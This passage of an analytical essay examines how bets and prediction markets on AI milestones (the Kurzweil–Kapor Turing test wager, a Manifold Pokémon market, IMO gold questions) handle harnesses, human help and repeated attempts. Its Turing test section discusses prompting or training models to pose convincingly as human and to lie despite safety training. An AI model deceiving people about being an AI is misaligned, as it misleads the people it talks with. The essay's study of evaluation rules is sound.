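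Only the wager has an explicit rule about tools. Its definition of a computer covers any nonbiological intelligence, including both hardware and software, and allows any form of technology. A system of ten models that vote on each reply would qualify, as would a program that adds typing errors and pauses. The wager excludes human participants whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Barnett's question and the Manifold market refer only to an AI or an AI system, so a multi-component system would almost certainly count there too.

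The obvious way to cheat is with hidden human help, since a person at the keyboard should pass easily. The wager rules this out by defining a computer so that it cannot include a biological human. Under Kurzweil's rules, there is also a three-person committee whose main job is to prevent cheating, and it specifies the equipment and the checks. He and Kapor each serve on the committee or name someone who will, and those two members choose the third. Barnett leaves the matter to Metaculus administrators, who will try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who break the rules. The Manifold market has no rule of its own on this.

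None of this covers help that people give in advance. An engineer might study how judges recognize a model, then write it a detailed life story. The engineer isn't part of the computer during the interview, and the wager allows fictional histories without specifying who may invent them.

The wager also allows repeated attempts. A committee member can call extra test sessions before the final one in 2029 by paying for them, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes at any time before the deadline. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must win. Unless the committee's detailed procedures prevent it, a rich supporter could keep paying for sessions until a computer passed.

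Safety training, by contrast, can make a capable model fail. AI companies train their chatbots to admit to being AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and look at how the participant refuses. A human would probably refuse too, but not in the polite, practised tone of a chatbot. Neither Barnett's original wording nor the wager addresses this. Barnett requires that the AI be instructed to pretend to be human, and the wager lets every participant lie, but these rules don't help a model whose training stops it from lying.

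A trader on Manifold claimed that no one will ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. Another thought the bet would most likely end with one of the two men conceding without a test. The first claim is too strong, because GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test with only a persona prompt. But such a prompt may not be enough for a two-hour test with an expert who is trying to expose the AI.

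How much this matters depends on whether the question requires someone to run the test. The phrase "capable of passing" in the Manifold market arguably covers a model that would pass if its developers removed the safety training. Barnett's question requires a credible report that an AI did pass. The wager also has its own forecasting questions, including Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only on the foundation's announcement of a winner, so results from other tests would not affect it.

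A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about the Samotsvety group's forecasts, takes the objection further, arguing that people might still find ways to tell an AI from a human long after AI had transformed the economy. The commenter adds that an AI could also pass the test and have little economic effect, for example because it cost more than the workers it might replace.

The Manifold market *In what year will we have AGI* doesn't count a failed Turing test against an AI if the judges identified it because it was too fast or too clever, or by a sign unrelated to its capability. A trader objected that the market still required an AI to deceive people to count as generally intelligent, since an honest AI would admit what it was. The market's creator suggested that the human participants could pretend to be AI versions of themselves. Everyone would then claim to be a machine,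 so asking "are you human?" would be useless. The trader replied that nobody would ever run such a test, which is probably right.

To pass the Turing test, a developer could train a separate copy of its model to impersonate people. That would be acceptable for questions that require only a Turing test. On question 5121, the same copy would also have to answer the knowledge questions, write the programs and direct the robot. If the training had damaged those abilities and the developer used the original model for those tasks, the copy would be a component specialized in conversation, which the unity clause excludes.

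## The Manifold market on a language model finishing Pokémon

In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player guides a young trainer through towns, forests and caves, catching creatures and battling with them. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. With all eight badges, the player can cross Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches, and then fight the Elite Four and a champion, who in the oldest games is the player's rival. *Pokémon Red* takes an average person about 26 hours to finish.

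In early 2025 Anthropic presented Pokémon as a test of its models, and one of its employees, David Hershey, streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing it on a stream called Claude Plays Pokémon. The Manifold user Sketchy opened a market, *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025), on whether any language model would finish a Pokémon game that year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished one on 2 May. The market resolved Yes on 10 June, based on a later run. Between those dates, Sketchy had to decide how much help a model could have and still count as the player.

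### The rules

Sketchy wrote the criteria with Claude's stream in mind and offered bounties for reasonable improvements. The model had to collect all the badges in one of the regular games and beat the Elite Four and the rival. It could try any number of times, though Sketchy reserved the right to reject an attempt that abused save states, which return an emulated game to an earlier moment. The criteria allowed notes files, custom prompts, document retrieval and unusual ways of passing information in and out, but not training the model specifically on Pokémon or on video games in general.

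The criteria banned assistance or steering during the game. Sketchy took this to mean help with a specific thing the model was stuck on. Developers could make general improvements during a run, as long as the model could afterwards complete the whole game without further changes. On 3 March, Sketchy confirmed that mid-run changes were allowed unless they gave hints about a particular obstacle.

Help from ordinary software had to be "minimal". Claude's harness included a route-finder, which walked the character to a spot Claude picked on the screen. Sketchy considered this "a little bit cheating" and wrote that something roughly twice as bad "would maybe start to not count". That gave traders a rough idea of the limit but no unit for measuring it. Counting the steps a tool saves, the obstacles it removes or the information it adds could have given different answers.

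### The Gemini and Claude harnesses

Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built the harness that Gemini used to play *Pokémon Blue*. His page about the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes the loop that the harness runs. The software takes a screenshot from an emulator, lays a grid over it, and sends it to Gemini with data from the game's memory, such as the player's position. Gemini replies with a button to press or hands the problem to another copy of itself. About every 100 actions, a summary replaces the older messages.

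The software also keeps a map and gives it to Gemini as text. According to a summary that traders discussed on Manifold, the map records every tile Gemini has seen, including objects and "warps", tiles such as doors and ladders that move the player elsewhere. The software calculates which tiles the player can currently reach and gives Gemini the list.

Three more copies of Gemini handle specific tasks. The Pathfinder plans routes by working through a search algorithm in its reasoning, without a route-finding program. The Boulder Puzzle Strategist works out which way to push the boulders in Victory Road. Guidance Gemini reviews the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggests what to do next, using the model's existing knowledge of the game. Joel Z considered giving it a published walkthrough but decided that would be unfair.

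*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an April 2025 comparison, found that the two harnesses had the same general design but differed a good deal in the details. Both supplied annotated screenshots and memory data, let the model save text, and used a second copy of the model as a critic.

| Job | Gemini's harness | Claude's harness in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering places | A program records every tile seen | Claude writes its own notes |
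| Knowing where it can walk | A program lists the reachable tiles on the current map | A program marks tiles on the current screen, with some errors |
| Finding a route | A second copy of Gemini, anywhere on the explored map | A program, but only to a spot on the screen |
| Boulder puzzles | Another copy of Gemini with its own prompt | No special help |

According to the comparison, Claude's route-finder was arguably the better tool because it reliably reached any valid spot. A commenter replied that Claude still had to work out roughly where to go and how to get around a wall, whereas Gemini's Pathfinder could cross half a map in one request. Pathfinder could not enter unexplored tiles, but in a turn or two it could retrace a maze that might take Claude all day. The commenter's argument seems stronger for a long game with many return trips.

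Under the market's rules, Gemini's Pathfinder didn't count as programmatic help, because it was a language model. The limit on such help depended on the kind of software used, regardless of how much work it took away from the main model.

### The completion on 2 May

Before Gemini finished, traders on *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* asked whether its harness qualified. Sketchy said the harness needed a closer look, and one trader suggested waiting until the run was nearer its end, when more people would have written about it.

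Gemini beat the game after about 106,500 actions and 816 hours. The same day, Julian Bradshaw, a trader who also followed these runs on the forum LessWrong, argued that the result shouldn't count because Joel Z had changed the harness too much during the run. He cited the boulder agent, which Joel Z had added partway through. Sketchy agreed that this was "significantly over the boundary" of the mid-run changes the rules allowed.

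On 14 April Joel Z had also added the Pathfinder, which got Gemini through a maze in the Rocket Hideout, an underground base. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he had tried telling Gemini directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. He writes on his own page that his interventions were general, apart from telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

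A pathfinder is useful throughout the game, so Joel Z could reasonably have called it a general improvement. The boulder agent is much harder to describe that way. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's own report about the runs, notes that this tool is for only one kind of puzzle. The market's original text banned help with specific obstacles, and adding the boulder agent partway through was that kind of help.

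Some people thought the objection was too strict. In a discussion of Bradshaw's running notes, *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, one commenter argued that the changes weren't cheating in a practical sense, because companies that use AI also have developers who notice where it fails and add special handling. That fairly describes how people deploy AI, but it doesn't make a run qualify under rules that exclude such handling during the run.

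The market's text also required that the final harness be able to beat the whole game. Another commenter wondered whether it could, because later changes might have broken something that worked earlier. Nobody knew the answer in early May. The stream had continued after the victory, and Gemini was soon lost in Mt. Moon, an early cave it had already crossed.

### The run that counted

Joel Z restarted the run on 17 May with the boulder agent already in place. He restarted again five days later because Claude Plays Pokémon was relaunching with Claude 4 and viewers wanted to watch the two models side by side. He promised not to change the prompts or tools and to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and reset the run.

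A trader asked whether this run could count, and on 4 June Sketchy said it could. The harness contained quite a lot of game-specific scaffolding, but the rules had never forbidden that, and Sketchy thought Gemini still had to direct its own progress through the game.

A trader called jack objected to the boulder agent, whose prompt explained in some detail how to reason about gates and switches. He thought this exceeded the limit on help, which was twice what Claude's route-finder provided. Sketchy also considered the boulder agent the worst part of the harness, but accepted it because language models were still making the decisions and the agent had been there from the start of the run. Bradshaw told jack that the agent was only Gemini with a different prompt. Sketchy agreed, but said a conventional program that solved the puzzles would have been different. jack accepted that he had misread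 the limit, which applied only to non-LLM help, and brought up the map instead.

Sketchy was inclined to think the map was not twice as bad as Claude's route-finder, but admitted that it provided much more. The final ruling was that the run would count if it finished, but that it was "on the edge" and any further help would be treated sceptically. Next to the ruling, the market page shows a 1,000-mana purchase that moved the price from 79% to 85%.

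The harness had changed slightly since the restart. A trader reported two fixes before Sketchy made the final ruling. The software now waited when another character walked into Gemini's path, and it no longer marked certain trees as impassable when the player had stored the item for cutting them down. Neither fix gave Gemini instructions, and both fit the original rule on general improvements.

They fit less well with a rule that appeared in the market's description on 4 June. Manifold adds AI-written summaries of a creator's comments to the description, and according to one of these, developers could intervene only if the model was stuck because of a system limitation. That condition came from Joel Z's description of his own run, which a trader had quoted, and Sketchy had said only that such a run would count. Anyone who relied on the summary would have concluded that waiting for other characters,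 a fix meant to save time, disqualified the run.

Gemini finished the restarted game in 36,801 actions and 406 hours, about a third of the actions and half the time of the first run. Some of the improvement may have come from the model, since Joel Z was using a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bradshaw reported no further changes to the harness. One trader, who had bet based on the earlier ruling, urged Sketchy to resolve the market without reconsidering. Sketchy replied that the delay was only to check Bradshaw's report, and then resolved the market Yes.

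### The objection to the map

When Bradshaw reported that Gemini had finished, he also passed on the objection of a Discord user, MrCheeze, that the map was "more like 100x as much help" as Claude's route-finder. MrCheeze's main example was the Safari Zone, a large park where the player has a limited number of steps and has to pay for each visit. Wandering at random doesn't work there, and MrCheeze argued that no current model could move efficiently enough without a map of the explored area.

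Bradshaw replied that the map counted as a notes file, which the rules allowed, because it contained only what Gemini had explored. He added that Claude had never reached the Safari Zone, so nobody knew whether it could get through by writing down its routes. OpenAI's o3 had gotten through, but with a similar mapping tool, so that result supports MrCheeze's argument at least as well as Bradshaw's.

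The comparison with a notes file is only partly convincing. The map differed from a walkthrough in an important way, because it withheld places that Gemini hadn't visited, but Gemini didn't write it. A model that keeps its own notes has to recognise a door, decide that it matters and record its position correctly, and in 2025 the models were bad at all of this. *Research Notes*, an experiment that ran Claude, Gemini and o3 on nearly the same harness in April 2025, found that the maps the models drew were often nonsense. Giving them data from the game's memory about where they could walk didn't solve the problem. Joel Z described the map as compensation for a mental map that language models couldn't yet build.

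The list of reachable tiles is even less like a notes file. The software recalculates it as the game changes, so it falls under the limit on programmatic help. Bradshaw's better argument for accepting the list was that Claude also received information about walkable tiles. The market was explicitly about Anthropic's test, so it presumably allowed harnesses of that general kind.

No one had measured whether the map was twice or a hundred times as helpful. Because luck makes a large difference, Gemini would have had to play several times with the map and several times without it. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year. The same kind of tool may also help more in one setup than in another. *Research Notes* reported that Claude seldom used the route-finder and described it as not much help,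 but suggested that the same kind of tool was hiding how badly Claude navigated on its public stream.

Later runs give some support to both sides. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, crossed the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps using its own notes. Bradshaw was right that a model could do this without an automatic map, but it took a stronger model than any playing in June.

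Opus 4.5 then got stuck at the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. It had taken 230,000 steps by the time of *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, and its successor, Opus 4.6, was stuck there for months. Neither could see the switches properly. Gemini had substantial help there from a map with labelled objects and a special agent for these puzzles.

In a closing comment, Sketchy acknowledged that some people might consider the map too much, but concluded that a language model "making its own decisions" had beaten Pokémon. Sketchy did not estimate how much the map had helped. Sketchy also wrote that the game no longer seemed a good benchmark, because developers were now building their harnesses to beat it, but remembered when it was unclear whether a language model could complete a sudoku.

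### Whether the rulings fit the text

The rulings on the boulder agent are consistent with each other and with the original criteria. Those criteria banned help with a specific obstacle during a run, but they allowed custom prompts and limited only non-LLM software. The same agent could therefore disqualify one run and be allowed in another.

However, this distinction is less meaningful than it looks. In both the accepted and the rejected run, Joel Z knew that Gemini needed a boulder agent because he had watched it play. Since the market allowed unlimited attempts, a developer could use one to find every obstacle, build a tool for each, and comply with the ban on mid-run help simply by starting again.

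But the restart did show that one nearly fixed harness could take a model through the whole game with nobody watching for the next obstacle. That is closer to what people usually mean when they say a system can finish a game. The restart also answered the doubt about whether later changes had broken earlier abilities.

The ruling on the map is harder to reconcile with the text. A program that records the world, labels it and calculates where the player can go seems to be more than "minimal" in the normal sense of the word. But Sketchy had hedged the limit so heavily, with "roughly", "maybe" and "start to", that almost any ruling would have fit it. Manifold's moderators leave defensible resolutions in place, so they would have had little reason to overturn this one. By the time Sketchy heard MrCheeze's objection, traders had also relied on the earlier ruling for several days, and reversing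 it would have been unfair to them.

The two decisions had very different effects on the outcome. Refusing the first run delayed the resolution by 39 days. About 20 of those days passed before the final restart, including five spent on a run that Joel Z abandoned in favor of a side-by-side stream, and the playthrough took about 17. The delay was mostly due to the time needed to replay a slow game rather than the time AI needed to acquire a missing ability. It didn't change the answer because the deadline was the end of the year, but a market that closed on 31 May would have resolved No.

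If Sketchy had refused to allow the map, the market might have resolved differently. Gemini didn't finish with a harness comparable to Claude's until about March 2026, and Claude didn't finish *Pokémon Red* until that May, with Opus 4.7. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 also completed a Pokémon game in 2025, so Sketchy could still have resolved the market Yes that year, but only after judging another harness.

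The rulings also affected at least one other market. *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* included an answer for another model beating the champion and linked to Sketchy's criteria instead of setting its own. That answer also resolved Yes.

### Two related questions

Another Manifold market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, had much looser rules on harnesses. The model had to play autonomously "beyond initial prompting, scaffolding (tool-use allowed) and setup", but the rules didn't limit what scaffolding a developer could build in advance. The word "initial" would probably have excluded the boulder agent that Joel Z added to Gemini's first run.

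One trader complained that Claude was already getting too much help and that the race might become a contest over who could write the best scaffolding. Another imagined an extreme case, an "AI" that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up the exact button presses to win from there, with 256 lists to cover every case. A language model with such a list as a tool would arguably satisfy this market's text but would clearly fail Sketchy's. That is a good reason to limit programmatic help, even if nobody can measure it precisely.

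The game's title turned out to matter more than the harness. Gemini had finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is almost identical to *Red* except that a few creatures appear in only one of them. Traders congratulated Gemini in May, but the market stayed open until 12 June, when it resolved Yes after a trader reported that o3 had beaten *Pokémon Red*. According to Bradshaw's notes, that run took about 388 hours and 18,000 actions and used an advanced harness like Gemini's. If Joel Z had chosen *Red*, the market might have resolved earlier, on Gemini's second run, without any difference in what the AI had done.

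Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) was about one project, so a victory by another company's model didn't count. On 3 July 2025, after Gemini and o3 had both finished, the question was still open with a community median of 13 July. The forecast put only a 4.9% chance on Claude not finishing by the end of the year, and still placed a quarter of its probability on dates before 12 June, which had already passed. There were only five forecasters, and some had evidently not updated, so the estimate was a weak measure of community opinion. By October there were eight forecasters, and the estimate had moved beyond 31 December.

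People who had watched Gemini's progress may have expected Claude to follow soon, and if so, they underestimated how much Gemini's harness contributed. Claude didn't finish the game until May 2026. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* admitted making the 2025 forecast too optimistic by sharing impressions of Claude's progress. The commenter also reported that forecasters did much better on a new Metaculus question for 2026, where from February they mostly expected a finish in May or June.

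A question that names a specific project doesn't need to describe an acceptable harness, but the project's harness can change. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and he let Claude press more buttons in one turn. He had also removed some help over time, including the critic and various visual hints. Nobody knows how well the earlier models would have done with the new version. One forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same problem because it uses the Claude Plays Pokémon scaffold as the limit on how much help a model may receive.

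### Results with a common harness

*The PokeAgent Challenge* describes a 2025 research competition designed partly to separate the contributions of models and harnesses. Systems played *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym leader, a stretch the organisers divided into 15 milestones. Unlike in most such tests, the game kept running in real time while a system was thinking, so a slow model lost time on every decision.

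Without a harness, the leading models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in dialogue loops. The organisers' harness combined a route-finding program with copies of the model that fought battles, solved gym puzzles, checked objectives and diagnosed why the system was stuck. With this harness, all the models in the table below beat the gym leader.

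| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning entry, neural networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40 minutes |
| Second place, neural networks trained by trial and error | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fastest entry with a language model playing through a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
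| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Only 6 of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the end. The winning team had a language model divide the game into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. Neither of the top two entries would have qualified under the rules of Sketchy's market, because their developers trained them specifically on Pokémon.

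Coding agents are the most useful comparison for the dispute over Gemini's map. Products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses with tools and memory, but their developers built them for programming. Karten and colleagues found that these agents lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions, even though the same underlying models succeeded with the organisers' harness. Scaffolding alone was therefore not enough, and the parts suited to this kind of game made a large difference. The results don't isolate the effect of a map, so they can't confirm MrCheeze's figure of a hundred.

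The comparison between models also has limits. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions, so part of its advantage came from responding faster. The team that finished fifth by time used the fewest actions, 649 against the winner's 1,608. According to the paper, even with a common harness, differences in the results don't reflect the models alone.

Models have since needed much less help. According to Bradshaw's notes, Anthropic's Claude Fable beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, in just over 50 hours with a harness that gave it only images of the game. GPT-5.5 had taken about an hour longer with a much more elaborate harness. Fable's run would have avoided the dispute over the map, but the only public evidence for it is two short, edited videos, one of which soon disappeared. Some viewers also suspected that Fable's training data included recordings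 of earlier runs. Sketchy's ban on game-specific training never became an issue in 2025. For a run like this, however, an adjudicator would have to decide whether such recordings count as game-specific training, and only Anthropic could say whether the model had seen them.

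## Questions on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The writer of a question about an existing contest can use the contest's rules, whereas the creator of the Pokémon market had to invent some. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants work alone with pen and paper and have 4.5 hours for three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold. The cutoff for gold varies by year and was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

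The writer of a question about an AI system winning gold has to decide whether the system must read the problems as printed, whether it can pass geometry problems to a separate component, and whether it can use more hardware to do more computation in the 4.5 hours. These questions don't arise for a student, who reads the printed problems and works alone.

### The Grand Challenge and the bet

Several forecasting questions refer to the IMO Grand Challenge, a committee's proposal to build an AI that could win gold. To avoid disputes over marking, the committee chose a "formal-to-formal" contest. The AI receives each problem in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof, and must answer in Lean. It gets no partial credit. The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems and may use any amount of computing power, but it can't query the internet. Its developers must release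 it as open source before the contest starts. The rules don't limit how many programs it may contain.

The committee described the rules as a preliminary proposal. In November 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in the Lean community's chat that the challenge was "basically an inactive idea". The rules still mattered because people had bet on them.

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, looking for a prediction on which they disagreed, bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). They staked only "epistemic credit", measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit for having given the event twice the probability. If none did, even if one won silver, Christiano would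 gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano summarised the terms as a gold medal "under time controls etc. of grand challenge", without specifying what "etc." covered. Yudkowsky had already rejected the open-source rule as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and had predicted "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's forecast was therefore about a system that existed before the July contest, while Yudkowsky's was about a capability that could appear as late as five months after it.

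Neither version had a unity clause, so a program could qualify by combining separate tools. One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought that existing equation solvers could already handle most IMO geometry once someone had put the problems into algebra. In an easy year such as 2015, the commenter thought, a program with separate tools for geometry and certain kinds of equation might score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. Christiano largely agreed. He had raised his estimate for gold after looking at past problems, because some years' problems could be easier for machines.

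### What each question allows

A user called Austin opened a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Austin confirmed that one acknowledgement would be enough even if the other person disagreed, although he would first give them time to confer. The likely winner of the bet could therefore have settled the market by declaring victory.

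In 2025 Christiano posted rules there for when he would concede. People could translate the problems into any formal language, as long as the translation wouldn't give a human competitor meaningful help. If a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer itself. Proofs could be in formal or ordinary language. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If a company wouldn't disclose the running time of a system that seemed to benefit from huge computing budgets, Christiano would assume it had taken longer.

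He also dealt with repeated attempts. One system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and write many candidate proofs, as long as it submitted only one, and it could use any automated rule to pick the most promising. A company could not run a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts of 4.5 hours each, and report whichever won. This sensibly limits best-of-k, because the alternatives have to share one system's time and hardware, and no person can choose the winner afterward. It doesn't limit luck across the industry, since a hundred companies could each enter and one success would be enough.

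"Built before the IMO" meant that the software was written, the computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, Christiano would give it the benefit of the doubt.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a separate market on the 2025 contest, had similar rules in its original description. A trader asked whether the AI had to be "singular" rather than a combination of several language models, and was told that any AI system counted, including one built from "multiple sub AIs".

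| | Human translation | Time | Internet | Several programs | When the system must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Problems arrive in Lean | 4.5 hours per session | Banned | No rule | Public before the first day |
| The bet, under Christiano's 2025 rules | Allowed if it gives no real help | 4.5 hours per day | No explicit rule | Allowed | Built and chosen before the contest |
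| Manifold's market on the 2025 contest | Allowed | 4.5 hours per session | Banned | Allowed | No prior access to the problems; result reported within a month |

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is mainly restricted to open-source AI. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes more of the Metaculus criteria, which count only the most recent IMO. This makes it less likely that a system saw the solutions in training. The $500 bet, made with Michael Vassar in early 2023, used similar conditions but dropped the open-source requirement. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to decide the outcome if the two bettors disagreed.

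A real-money market in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* would resolve Yes only if the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize showed that "any AI" had won gold by the end of 2025. The AIMO Prize is a $10 million fund for publicly shared AI models, and its organisers want AI to read the problems in the same format as students do. So an entry that reads the problems in a formal language could meet the Grand Challenge's format requirement but not the AIMO Prize's.

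### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two of its systems together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean and trains itself on the ones it finds, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program that reasons by fixed rules, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

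People translated the problems into formal language by hand. One solution took minutes and the others took up to three days. The IMO organisers provided the problems, but Google DeepMind had two mathematicians, rather than the contest's own markers, grade the answers under the IMO's scoring rules. They were the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

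The translation led to an argument about how much humans had contributed. Problem 6 asks for the smallest possible value of a certain number, and the Lean statement that AlphaProof proved already contains the answer, 2. In a discussion of the result, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), one commenter concluded that the system had only had to prove an answer it was given. Others replied that it had found the answer itself, and Gowers confirmed this. The program had generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a shortlist. The commenter marked the objection as probably retracted.

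It was still reasonable to check whether the translator had filled in the answer, because doing so removes a substantial part of the problem. Problems that ask for an answer are common. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, pointed out that all five non-geometry problems in 2025 asked contestants to determine something. He published his own Lean versions and argued that competing formal systems should all use one agreed set, since a system might otherwise do better simply because its translator had phrased a problem more conveniently.

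AlphaGeometry 2 writes its proofs in its own notation, so whoever translated the geometry problem into that notation effectively chose which system would attempt it. This is only a small amount of human help with coordinating the two programs, because a simple classifier could recognise a geometry problem. Christiano's rules would permit it, since they allow "any language of their choosing".

### If the 2024 system had scored 29

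If AlphaProof had received one point for partial progress on a combinatorics problem, its total would have been 29, and the result would have been reported as a gold medal. Under the Grand Challenge rules, its total would still have been 28, because partial progress earns nothing. Each complete solution earns seven points, so a system under these rules needs five to reach a cutoff of 29. Christiano's 2025 rules also exclude partial credit.

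If the cutoff had been 28, the result would have depended on the time limit, and the partial-credit rule wouldn't have mattered. This was close to what Christiano had feared, since he expected a machine's best chance to come in a year with a cutoff of 28 or lower. Only the geometry solution clearly fits within 4.5 hours. If the other three took longer, the combined system scored seven points under contest conditions, which would earn a student an honourable mention.

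One commenter in the 2024 discussion called the time limit "kind of a cop-out", because the work could probably run in parallel on more machines. The Grand Challenge does allow unlimited hardware. If the work divided perfectly, sixteen times as many machines could do three days of computing in 4.5 hours. But AlphaProof also trained during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, and later rounds of training depend on earlier ones. Another commenter said a system that had actually run in parallel would be different, but this one was too slow to count. The second reading is better, because the bet was about a system that could do it without more hardware.

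The training during the contest might have caused a separate dispute under Christiano's rule against adjusting a system after seeing the problems. The training seems acceptable because Google DeepMind built the training loop beforehand and the system applied it to itself. In Gemini's Pokémon run, by contrast, people added the boulder agent partway through, after watching the system fail.

| Question | Likely outcome with 29 points in 2024 | Reason |
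|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Not met | Too slow, not open source, one proof not in Lean, and no partial credit |
| The bet, in Christiano's version | Not met | Too slow |
| The bet, in Yudkowsky's version | Disputed | "Technical capability" might not require the contest's time limit |
| Manifold's market on the bet | Disputed | Either man could have settled it |
| Metaculus | Still open | Not open source |
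| The $500 bet | Disputed | Mowshowitz might have had to decide whether a three-day run counts as competing |
| The real-money market | Probably No | Neither outside body's rules fit the system |

None of these questions would clearly have resolved Yes. Whether two systems worked together would hardly have mattered in any of these disputes, though it could have decided how a Metaculus AGI question resolved.

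### Two gold-level scores in 2025

OpenAI announced a score of 35 out of 42 on Saturday, 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced the same score on Monday, 21 July. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. The score was exactly the cutoff for gold, and all of it came from complete solutions, so the ban on partial credit made no difference.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's system read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit. It could explore and combine several possible solutions before answering. Its developers had given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on approaching IMO problems. IMO coordinators graded the answers by the same criteria as the students' and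 confirmed that they were complete and correct. The coordinators did not validate the system or the process behind it, so the time limit and the rest of the set-up remain Google's claims.

OpenAI's result had less outside confirmation. According to the company's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), an experimental language model worked through two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof and had to agree. OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check the mathematics, but it had arranged the grading itself. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest, that nobody had offered it a natural-language option, and that it had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

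The same post quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against comparing such results with one another or with students' scores. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the problems in an easier format, or lets all six work together and submits only their best answer. A team that might not reliably win bronze could then win gold. He also imagined a leader who withdraws without reporting the result when the team does badly.

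Some of Tao's changes resemble what the laboratories did. Google DeepMind's 2024 system had extra time and translated problems, and its 2025 system had hints and could pursue several lines of thought at once. The post replies that nearly all students would still score zero with most of this help, so the details matter mainly for comparing one AI with another. This is persuasive about ability, but it doesn't help resolve a question with a time limit, where a detail such as running time can decide the outcome.

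Both results were good enough under the bet's rules. Christiano accepted natural-language proofs, would rely on a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and gave prompt announcements the benefit of the doubt. His rules didn't restrict general hints. Google's collection of solutions is a slightly harder case, since students can't bring books into the exam, but a ban on querying the internet wouldn't cover it.

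Other companies entered with formal systems. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) claims a gold-level result with software-verified proofs, so no person needed to check them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Harmonic's system solved five problems and ByteDance's solved four, but that people had to adapt the questions to the systems' language limitations. Harmonic's approach was closer to the original Grand Challenge than either of the more famous results.

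### Letter, spirit and settlement

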